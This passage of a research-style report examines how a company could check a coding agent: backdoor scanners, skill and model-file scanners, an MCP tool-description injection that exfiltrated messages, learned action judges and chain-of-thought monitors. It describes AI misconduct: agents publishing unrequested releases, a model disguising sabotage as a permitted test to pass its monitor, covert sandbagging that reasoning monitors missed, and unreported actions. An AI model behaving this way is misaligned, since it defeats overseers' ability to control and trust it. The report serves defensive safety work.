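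The results were very different for programs designed to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle built such programs for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that ran each program for the full time limit correctly judged the programs designed to defeat it. He concludes that the problem is "adversarial, not typical".

Random programs of up to 24 instructions are not much like an agent's patches, and Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that they show how real agents behave. A weakened signature check, for example, might do nothing wrong until the first forged payment arrives, months after any trial run. But the contrast between random and designed programs probably applies to patches too. Measured detection rates are more useful to the company than Rice's theorem if the main worry is honest mistakes, but the worst case matters more if an attacker can study the checker and try again.

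Even then, the company doesn't have to accept a patch just because nobody can prove it harmful. A reviewer could reject the Goldbach program without knowing any mathematics, since fixing a date doesn't require searching for prime numbers. Rejecting a good patch often does little harm, because the agent can write a simpler one. A monitor that blocks a good action halfway through a job may do more harm, as in the earlier case of the half-replaced payment key.

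## What can be learned by inspecting the files an agent is built from

The payment company can also inspect the coding agent's weights, prompts, skill files, tool descriptions and memory before giving it any work. The weights are the hardest to inspect, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way an engineer reads a patch. But the company has good reason to try, because a model with a planted backdoor could write the patch in variant B whenever a bug report contained a certain phrase.

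Checking the weights can mean answering any of three questions:

- Is this the file that the developer released? A signature can answer this.
- Will opening the file run hidden code? A scanner for the file format can often answer this.
- How will the model behave? Neither a signature nor a format scanner helps with this.

### Signatures on model files

The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reports that it works with models of any format or size. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, listing every file in a model with its hash and then signing the list. A customer can then check the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (the file that governs how text is split into tokens) together.

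Google (2025) recommends signing models partly because it regards their weights as "uninspectable". As with a signed software package, a valid signature doesn't show that the model is harmless, because the developer may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. Signatures also help only if customers check them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that people still have to set up this check by hand when their servers download a model.

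Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy instead of the file that the developer signed. A quantized copy stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and it often comes from a third party. The third party can sign the copy, but a dishonest one can also sign an altered copy. To confirm that a copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

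In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies. None recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the record. In a small trial, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The problem therefore seems to be mainly poor record-keeping, at least for recent files. Even an exact match doesn't show that a file is safe, because an honest conversion of a malicious original also produces matching hashes.

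### Hidden code in model files

Some model files contain instructions that the computer carries out as it opens them. The best-known format is Pickle, which Python programs use to save and rebuild objects. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a program of their choice, so the harm occurs before the model produces any output. Newer formats such as Safetensors store only data.

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found Pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3 per cent) on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They also found that PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Such scanners mostly check which functions a file imports, but the same function can be used to rebuild part of a model or to do damage.

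DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, follows a model file's loading instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then assesses how the file uses each function. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it flagged all the malicious ones and 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues also built the benchmark, so the result needs independent confirmation. Scanners can also fail for mundane reasons. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes one that detected a malicious file under some file names but not others.

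The payment company can avoid much of this risk by accepting only formats that store data. But a poisoned model contains no hidden program for a scanner to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the model has learned to behave differently when it encounters a trigger, and that this behavior is spread through the same numbers as everything else it has learned.

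### Searching for planted behaviour

Microsoft built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without knowing in advance what they are or what they do. It relies on three observations about backdoored models. First, the trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. Second, these models tend to reproduce pieces of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Third, a fragment of the trigger often works as well as the whole phrase. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious strings, scores them and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

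Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft acknowledges that triggers are harder to reconstruct when the output varies, as it does when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code. The trigger for a backdoor that produced variant B would be harder to reconstruct for the same reason.

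Microsoft's scanner has to run the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find the trigger without doing so. The method applies to a fine-tuned model, which is one that somebody has trained further from a published base model, and works roughly like this:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what the extra training changed.
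2. Measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary.
3. Make the same measurement on a few clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning amplifies some tokens.
4. Rank the tokens by how far the suspect's score exceeds the clean average, measured in standard deviations.

In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, one with 360 million parameters. But Khilar found that an attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor. The study used an artificial task, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters. Size may matter, because in earlier work that Khilar cites, a different weight-based detector scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65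 on models with 7 billion, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Cryptographers have also shown how to build networks with planted behaviour that nobody can feasibly find, even with all the weights.

Sometimes a search finds only the general topic of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". Its method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. The ranking would still help an investigator decide what to test next.

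Interpretability researchers try to identify the parts of a network that represent particular things. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, but removing certain other features suppressed it. An auditor who finds where a model recognises a trigger may therefore not know how to disable the behaviour.

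Hidden behaviour doesn't always depend on a trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. They then gave an investigating agent various tools. The most effective ones used other models to write varied prompts for the audited model, so the agent learned most by questioning the model. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Models trained on examples of the behaviour were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it.

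All these studies look for behaviour that researchers deliberately fine-tuned into a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success on such models may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. For the payment company, natural behaviour includes that of the overeager agent in variant C, which publishes a release although nobody trained it to. If a scan finds a trigger, the company should reject the model. A clean scan is much weaker evidence for accepting it, especially if the model is large.

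### Proving properties of neural networks

Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than a scan. It proves that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a given range, rather than testing a sample of inputs.

A very small network with one input x between 0 and 1 calculates h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x), and outputs y = h₁ + h₂. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each of h₁ and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so considering them separately shows only that y is at most 2. If we split the range at x = 0.5, h₁ is 0 in the lower half and h₂ is 0 in the upper half, so y is at most 1 in both, which completes the proof. The leading tools similarly calculate bounds on the output and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, but a large network can require an enormous number of splits.

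In the classic example, from 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verification method called Reluplex and applied it to networks designed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks take five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and score five possible instructions. One property to verify is that when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict. This is easy to write as a range for each input and a condition on the scores.

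Researchers still use the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters, in an annual competition for verification tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

That is about 94 per cent, but many of the networks are tiny. Nearly a third of the problems concern a sentence classifier with around 4,000 parameters. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues list, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, and only 18 problems involve it. One benchmark uses transformers, the design behind language models, but its two networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters because they were kept small enough to verify. The properties are often narrow too, for example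 that an image keeps its label when no pixel changes by more than one brightness level in 255.

Even if the tools could handle a language model, the company would still need a property to prove. "The other aircraft is straight ahead" corresponds to a range of numbers, but "the user has not asked for a release" doesn't, because changing one word in a request can reverse its meaning and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. Mirto and colleagues make a similar point about goals such as "use tools safely", which depend on context and unfold over time. "Acts within its authority" also depends on who gave the instruction and what they had already approved. A proof about one call to the model would not cover variant C. The company would do better to verify the ordinary software around the model, for example by proving that it never publishes a package without a recorded approval.

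### Prompts, skill files and tool descriptions

A prompt or skill file is easy to read, but reading it doesn't tell people what an agent will do with it. For an ordinary program, the rules of the programming language determine what each instruction does, even though Rice's theorem prevents any tool from working out all the consequences. No such rules determine how a model will act on a skill file. Given the instruction "before a release, tidy up anything that is out of date", one model might update the list of changes, another might delete old payment keys, and a third might ask what the author meant. The result also depends on the user's request, the other text in the context and the agent's permissions. If a company reviews a skill file and later switches to a new model, the review doesn't cover how the new model will use the file.

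This helps explain why skill scanners disagree. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 entries in the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three agreed on only 446. One of the scanners was a language model, and it alone flagged 15,874. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners and found only 33 skills that all five flagged. Koi.ai's count of harmful skills might therefore have been quite different with another scanner.

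Disagreement doesn't show which scanner is right, so it helps to test them on skills with known labels. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) did this with skills from sources that it had kept out of its training data:

| Detector | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| A simple classifier trained on word frequencies | 95.6% | 62.4% |

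None of these would work well for deciding which skills to allow. The first two let almost everything through, and the classifier would block most harmless skills. The test used fixed settings for the three existing scanners, so other settings might do better. Adding a language model to the scanner doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner with its optional language model turned on, using a small 8-billion-parameter model, and still found too many false alarms.

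*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a public library of skills, includes a typical false alarm. Some rules flag a skill that reads its own access key and calls its own service, because it resembles a skill that steals keys. To tell the difference, a reviewer has to know whose key it is and who runs the service. The maintainers ask users to check each finding against the skill itself before acting on it. They also cite a survey in which most suspicions were dropped once researchers compared the flagged skill with the rest of its repository.

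Tool descriptions can also change after a company has approved them. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* recounts that a user approved what looked like a harmless trivia tool, and its server then replaced the description with one that contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to send a WhatsApp message, the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker through a legitimate WhatsApp tool, which was a trusted channel.

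The company can store a hash of each tool's description when it approves the tool, and block the tool if the hash changes. That would have stopped this attack, but it wouldn't stop a tool from returning harmful instructions in its results, because the results don't exist until the agent calls the tool.

### Memory that changes after the inspection

An agent that forgets everything after each task starts the next one in the condition the company inspected. *Always-On Agents* points out that much of the reasoning about agent safety assumes this kind of agent. If the prompt is clean and the permissions are right, the designer has to consider only one task at a time. But when an agent has persistent memory, what it stored last month can affect what it does today.

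Suppose the company inspects the coding agent on Monday, when its memory is empty. On Wednesday an engineer tells it to publish an urgent date fix without waiting, and the agent saves a note that date fixes should go out immediately. The next week another engineer asks for a date fix, and the agent publishes a release that the engineer didn't request. The hashes of the weights, prompts and skill files haven't changed since the inspection. No attacker was involved, and the note was accurate on the day the agent wrote it.

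*Always-On Agents* describes several ways this can happen. A saved preference can fill in part of a tool call, and an old summary can override newer evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. An agent may also turn one successful task into a procedure and repeat it where it doesn't fit. Deleting the original record may not solve the problem if the agent has already copied its content into a summary.

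The company could treat the memory as another artefact and hold each new entry until someone has checked it. But the entries are also text with no fixed behaviour, so a reviewer on Wednesday could easily approve the note about date fixes. A simpler approach is to clear the memory before any task where a mistake would be serious, though the agent would then have to relearn useful facts about the code. If the company keeps the memory, it should repeat its tests as the contents change. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Of the 262 papers in the mapping study by Mirto and colleagues, 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 about whether evidence for a system stays valid over time.

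### What a clean set of tests can show

Nobody can tell how an agent will behave from its files alone, so companies also run it on test tasks before using it. These tests sample the agent's behaviour, and simple statistics show how much confidence a result with no problems justifies.

Suppose the agent completes n test tasks without publishing an unrequested release. Let p be the probability that it fails on any one task, and assume that the tasks are independent. The probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, we set this probability to 5 per cent:

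(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This value of p is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the agent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. After 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1 per cent. If the company then gave the agent 5,000 tasks a year, it could not rule out around 50 unrequested releases. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

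The same calculation applies to tests of scanners. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. (For such a small n, the exact formula is better than 3/n.)

The bound also depends on the tests being independent and typical of real use. Running the same date fix 300 times shows how consistently the agent handles that fix, but very little about how it handles other requests. Short tests may miss problems that appear only in long runs, as OpenAI found with its model for long tasks. If the company changes the model, adds a tool or lets the memory grow, the old result no longer applies to the agent it is using.

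Backdoors are even harder to find by testing, because a million clean runs won't show how the model responds to a trigger phrase that never appeared in them. The bound also doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't pick their inputs at random.

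## How far learned monitors and reasoning traces can be relied on

Tests before deployment cover only some of the situations an agent will meet, so the company needs a way to judge the rest as they come up. Often the policy is "do only what the user would accept", which nobody can turn into a list of forbidden commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log. A user told Claude Code to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A fixed rule against deleting jobs would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the agent from doing what the user asked.

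Developers who write their own rules have the same problem. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines plain-language security rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code. Using a classifier, it estimates that the product's built-in permission settings could enforce 16.6 per cent of these rules, and 6.9 per cent of those about authorisation or approval. Human labels suggest that even the 16.6 per cent figure is much too high. The settings can't enforce "never commit secrets", for example, because that rule depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't inspect.

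A trained model acting as a judge can at least read the request and estimate whether an action falls within it.

### How a learned judge reaches a decision

In auto mode, a model approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. When Anthropic first described auto mode, that model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic gives the judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Some actions never reach the judge, including reading files and editing files inside the project. In the payment example, the judge would therefore not check the edit in variant B. Anthropic relies on people to review such edits through version control. The outgoing request in variant A and the command to publish in variant C would normally reach the judge.

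The model judges actions by following written instructions, which list more than twenty kinds of action to block by default, with some exceptions, and explain how to decide whether the user authorised an action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. The model should also judge what an action really does, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model has to consider the script's contents.

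The threshold determines how suspicious an action must look before the system blocks it. Some judges give each action a score s between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the action if s is at least the threshold t. Lowering t catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic sets its threshold in words instead. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If its answer is to block, it reviews the same input again, reasoning at length, and its second answer is final.

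| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removes most of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many harmful actions. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the action was permitted. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

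### Unfamiliar situations and long traces

A judge may do well on the cases its developers had in mind and worse on new ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a two-week test by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the ones that succeeded. Anthropic improved the judge, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved judge caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

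So the improvement partly carried over to new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to make the judge fail, so 7 per cent isn't the miss rate to expect in ordinary work. The new attacks also came from the same testers, and a company's own tools and habits could differ much more from the cases used to improve the judge. Anthropic improved the judge mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public, which suggests that some of the misses happened because the judge lacked information rather than because it judged poorly.

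Long traces make some monitors much less accurate but hardly affect others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent traces of 2 to 64 turns. When the monitors saw a single trace that contained no evidence of the problem, as with the version number that leaked part of a key, they did no better than chance at any length. When they had a pair of traces and a rule to apply, two of the seven were nearly perfect on short traces but barely better than chance on long ones. Their scores on short traces did not predict this drop, so a company has to test its monitor on traces as long as the ones its agent produces.

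Anthropic reports that its judge blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. In the study, which had 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. But a judge can recognise such a command without remembering the rest of the session, so the study provides little evidence about harms like variant C, where the judge has to compare a permitted command with a request made much earlier.

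### Hostile text and shared errors

A judge that reads the whole trace also reads text that may be meant to mislead it. The trace may include prompt injections, and the agent can describe a forbidden action as if someone had approved it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an example from a test in which OpenAI told the model to commit sabotage. The model presented a change that bypassed monitoring as a small, permitted test. The monitor could see both the model's reasoning and its actions, but didn't flag the change.

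For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tool results from what the judge sees. When it put them back, the judge did worse on overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked things the user had clearly asked for. But without the tool results, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the judge can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

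The agent still reads hostile text even if the judge doesn't, so Anthropic scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Willison, a developer who writes about prompt injection, says Anthropic is making "big claims" here.

The result is more informative about the models than about the judge, because on average only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded even with auto mode switched off. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model. Ten attempts at the same injection are not independent tests. If we count only the 72 different injections, the formula for clean test results gives an upper bound of about 4 per cent on the success rate.

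Errors shared between the agent and the judge are harder to measure. In auto mode, both are Claude models, and OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Astra in its tests. If similar training leads two models to misread a request in the same way, the judge will approve the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's results are consistent with this. An agent that thinks "clean up the PR" allows it to overwrite history has made the same mistake as a judge that approves the command. The judge also missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic data thefts. But thefts may be easier to recognise, and Anthropic doesn't report how another company's judge would do on the same agent's actions, so its figures can't show whether shared errors explain the difference.

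Human reviewers and models can also miss the same things. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (about 5 per cent). As with the reviewing models on SecPRBench, a second reviewer therefore adds less than it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

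### Reasoning traces as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can show why an agent did something. In variant C, the agent might write, "Nobody asked for a release, but customers need this today." The list of actions alone would not show whether the agent had misunderstood the request or knowingly gone beyond it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use the reasoning trace to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions. If a harmful action requires reasoning, a monitorable trace shows the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects how the model reached its decision. A trace might leave out much of the model's reasoning and still contain enough for the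 monitor to detect a dangerous action.

OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025, and its system card for Astra describes how they work. One model does a task, and a second model answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds of test:

- The researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether this affected the answer.
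- The task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
- The result has a property that researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding test, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of positives and clears 90 per cent of negatives scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

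OpenAI compared monitors that saw only a model's actions and outputs, only its reasoning, or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that couldn't, and longer reasoning generally helped. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in small models. In several examples from one model, the reasoning mentioned the link to a hint but the final answer left it out. These examples were hand-picked, but they illustrate how a monitor that sees only outputs can miss what influenced a model.

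These findings don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the judge, because the tasks are different. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's answer alone whether a hint influenced it, but a command that deletes a database is suspicious whatever the agent was thinking. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a harmful plan behind harmless-looking actions, and a judge that looks at actions can catch a harmful action even if the agent hid its reasons.

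### The fall in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the standard tests, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra at most reasoning lengths, and monitors that saw everything generally did worse too. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning traces, which often omitted the evidence or were nearly empty. The gap narrowed when the traces were longer, but it remained in two of the tests, partly because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that the researchers' change had influenced.

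Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test where both models secretly passed on confidential figures, however, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures less skilfully.

OpenAI also tested what Astra could do when told to avoid detection. When Astra deliberately did badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In sabotage tests, monitors that also saw the actions did much better, and a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught almost every attempt. Unlike a damaging command, which leaves evidence in the log, a wrong answer can look like an honest mistake.

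The UK's AI Security Institute looked for an explanation by testing what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. But the fall in the standard tests occurred without that instruction. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, therefore argues that people should already have less confidence in these monitors. It also notes that OpenAI's evidence that Astra is well aligned comes partly from the model's reasoning traces, so that evidence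 is weaker if the traces have become less informative.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. The commentary also disputes this inference, on the grounds that a model can write down the innocent parts of a plan and leave out only the incriminating part. That seems right, so evasion could be less limited than OpenAI suggests.

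The cause of the decline is also disputed. Astra uses a looped design, which repeats some of the model's internal calculation before it writes anything. OpenAI is fairly confident that this design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning text, and links that control to the model's greater ability to work without written reasoning. The commentary attributes only part of the decline to capability. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

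OpenAI says researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. It is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity, and training methods that encourage readable reasoning without teaching the model to hide things. It also mentions "confessions" as a possible source of evidence. It regards monitoring as an extra layer of protection, and says nothing can substitute for a well-aligned model. It promises not to accept a further decline beyond some limit without new evidence that models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but doesn't specify the limit.

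The payment company would have another problem, because OpenAI normally gives its customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text. In the institute's tests on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing.

### Reading activations before a tool call

A language model calculates large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A monitor can read these directly, even if the model writes no reasoning. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (May 2026), who work at the bank Barclays, tested whether activations could predict an agent's next step. They used recorded tasks from an NVIDIA dataset and two models with public weights, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

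The method has three steps. Just before each possible tool call, the monitor averages the activations over the last 32 tokens in several layers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts them into a list z of features, most of which are zero at any one time. A simple classifier, or probe, then calculates the probability that the task requires a tool:

p = σ(w·z + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Another probe predicts whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk. The features that mattered most for predicting whether a tool is needed often involved numbers or formal language, while several of those that mattered most for predicting risk involved passwords and logins.

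| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool need: accuracy | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Risk: accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk: accuracy if the answer were always "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk calls correctly identified | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |
| Risk: agreement with labels on a different benchmark | 46.6% | 43.7% |

Nearly nine in ten calls were low-risk, so always answering "low" would be almost as accurate as the risk probe. The probe is still useful because it found about 70 per cent of the high-risk calls, all of which that strategy would miss. On a different benchmark, its ratings matched the labels less than half the time. In one example, it rated all five steps of a trading task as high-risk, although two of them only looked up information. The probe for tool need transferred better, agreeing with the labels 87.7 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7 per cent for Gemma.

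The argument for this kind of monitoring is that it warns people before the agent acts and doesn't depend on what the model writes. That independence matters more if reasoning traces are becoming less informative. Tatsat and Shater add that the features help people investigate a warning. They accept some loss of accuracy for this, since probes that read the raw activations did better on the NVIDIA data, scoring 81.8 and 81.0 per cent for tool need.

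A probe also needs validation, and it depends on correctly labelled training examples. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk by keywords, so "high risk" describes the kind of tool rather than any observed harm. Sending an email counts as high-risk whether or not the user asked for it, and so does running a shell command, which coding agents do constantly. Once the agent has proposed a call, a lookup table could assign the same labels without a probe. A feature that responds to passwords may show only that the conversation mentions passwords.

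Tatsat and Shater removed some of the features to see whether they mattered. For GPT-OSS, removing the top ten changed 4 of 10 decisions. For Gemma, removing the top 200 changed only 1 of 10. These were changes in the probe's decisions, so they don't show that the features control what the agent does. The study also doesn't test whether the probes catch harmful actions that other monitors miss, which is what a company would most want to know. A company that rents a closed model usually can't read its activations, so it would have to rely on the provider.

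### Comparing reports with logs

Some questions don't need a learned judge at all. Bosch calls the comparison he recommends, between an agent's reported and real actions, "a diff, not an opinion". Let R be the set of actions the agent reported and L the set in the log. A short program can find two kinds of mismatch:

- Actions in L but not in R are ones the agent took and didn't report, such as the two extra refunds.
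- Actions in R but not in L are ones the agent reported but didn't take. If the coding agent claims that it ran the tests and the log contains no test run, the claim is false or the log is incomplete.

The wording of the agent's report cannot make the program ignore a mismatch. But the company must make the two lists comparable, for example by requiring the agent to report each action in a fixed format that names the tool and its target. A sentence such as "I tidied up the release files" could describe many actions, and working out which ones would again require judgement. The log must also be complete, and the agent must not be able to alter it. If the log records only that the agent ran a script, as it might in variant A, the lists may match even though the log is incomplete.

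The comparison also can't show whether an action was acceptable. If the agent in variant C honestly reports that it published a release, the lists match even though nobody asked for the release. The company could catch this by comparing the releases in the log with recorded approvals.

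## Error rates, workload and delay

A monitor that is right 99 times out of 100 could still raise mostly false alarms, because almost everything a coding agent does is harmless. Security engineers call this the base-rate problem and encountered it long before language-model agents existed.

### The base-rate problem

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to introduce the problem. The test is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick and the test finds 99 of them, but it also gives a positive result to 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being sick.

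Axelsson applied this to intrusion detection, in which software searches a computer system's logs for signs of an attack. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

He imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The probability that a given record comes from an intrusion, P(I), is then 0.00002. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only two-thirds of its alarms are real if it flags one harmless record in 100,000, and about 2 per cent are real if it flags one in 1,000. The detection rate matters much less than the false-alarm rate. If the detector catches only 70 per cent of intrusions but flags one harmless record in 100,000, 58 per cent of its alarms are still real.

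These frequencies were assumptions, and Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also mentions old advice for burglars to attempt break-ins during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

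### A month of agent work

Suppose the payment company's agents complete 5,000 sessions in a month. Each session involves 200 actions and produces one patch, so the agents take 1,000,000 actions in all. In ten of the sessions, the agent takes one harmful action. Six of these actions are visible in the patch, like the weakened signature check in variant B, and four are visible only in the trace, like the copied credential in variant A.

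The table compares three checks, with invented error rates.

| Check | Items judged | Harms caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step monitor: catches 90% of harmful actions, flags 0.5% of harmless ones | 1,000,000 actions | 9 of 10 | About 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Session monitor: catches 90% of harmful sessions, flags 1% of harmless ones | 5,000 sessions | 9 of 10 | About 50 | 15% |
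| Patch gate: catches 5 of the 6 visible harms, flags 2% of the other patches | 5,000 patches | 5 of 10 | About 100 | 5% |

The session monitor has twice the step monitor's false-alarm rate per item, but it raises only a hundredth as many false alarms because it judges far fewer items. To raise as few, the step monitor could flag no more than one in 20,000 harmless actions. A buyer therefore learns little from a false-alarm rate unless the vendor also says whether it is per action, per session or per patch.

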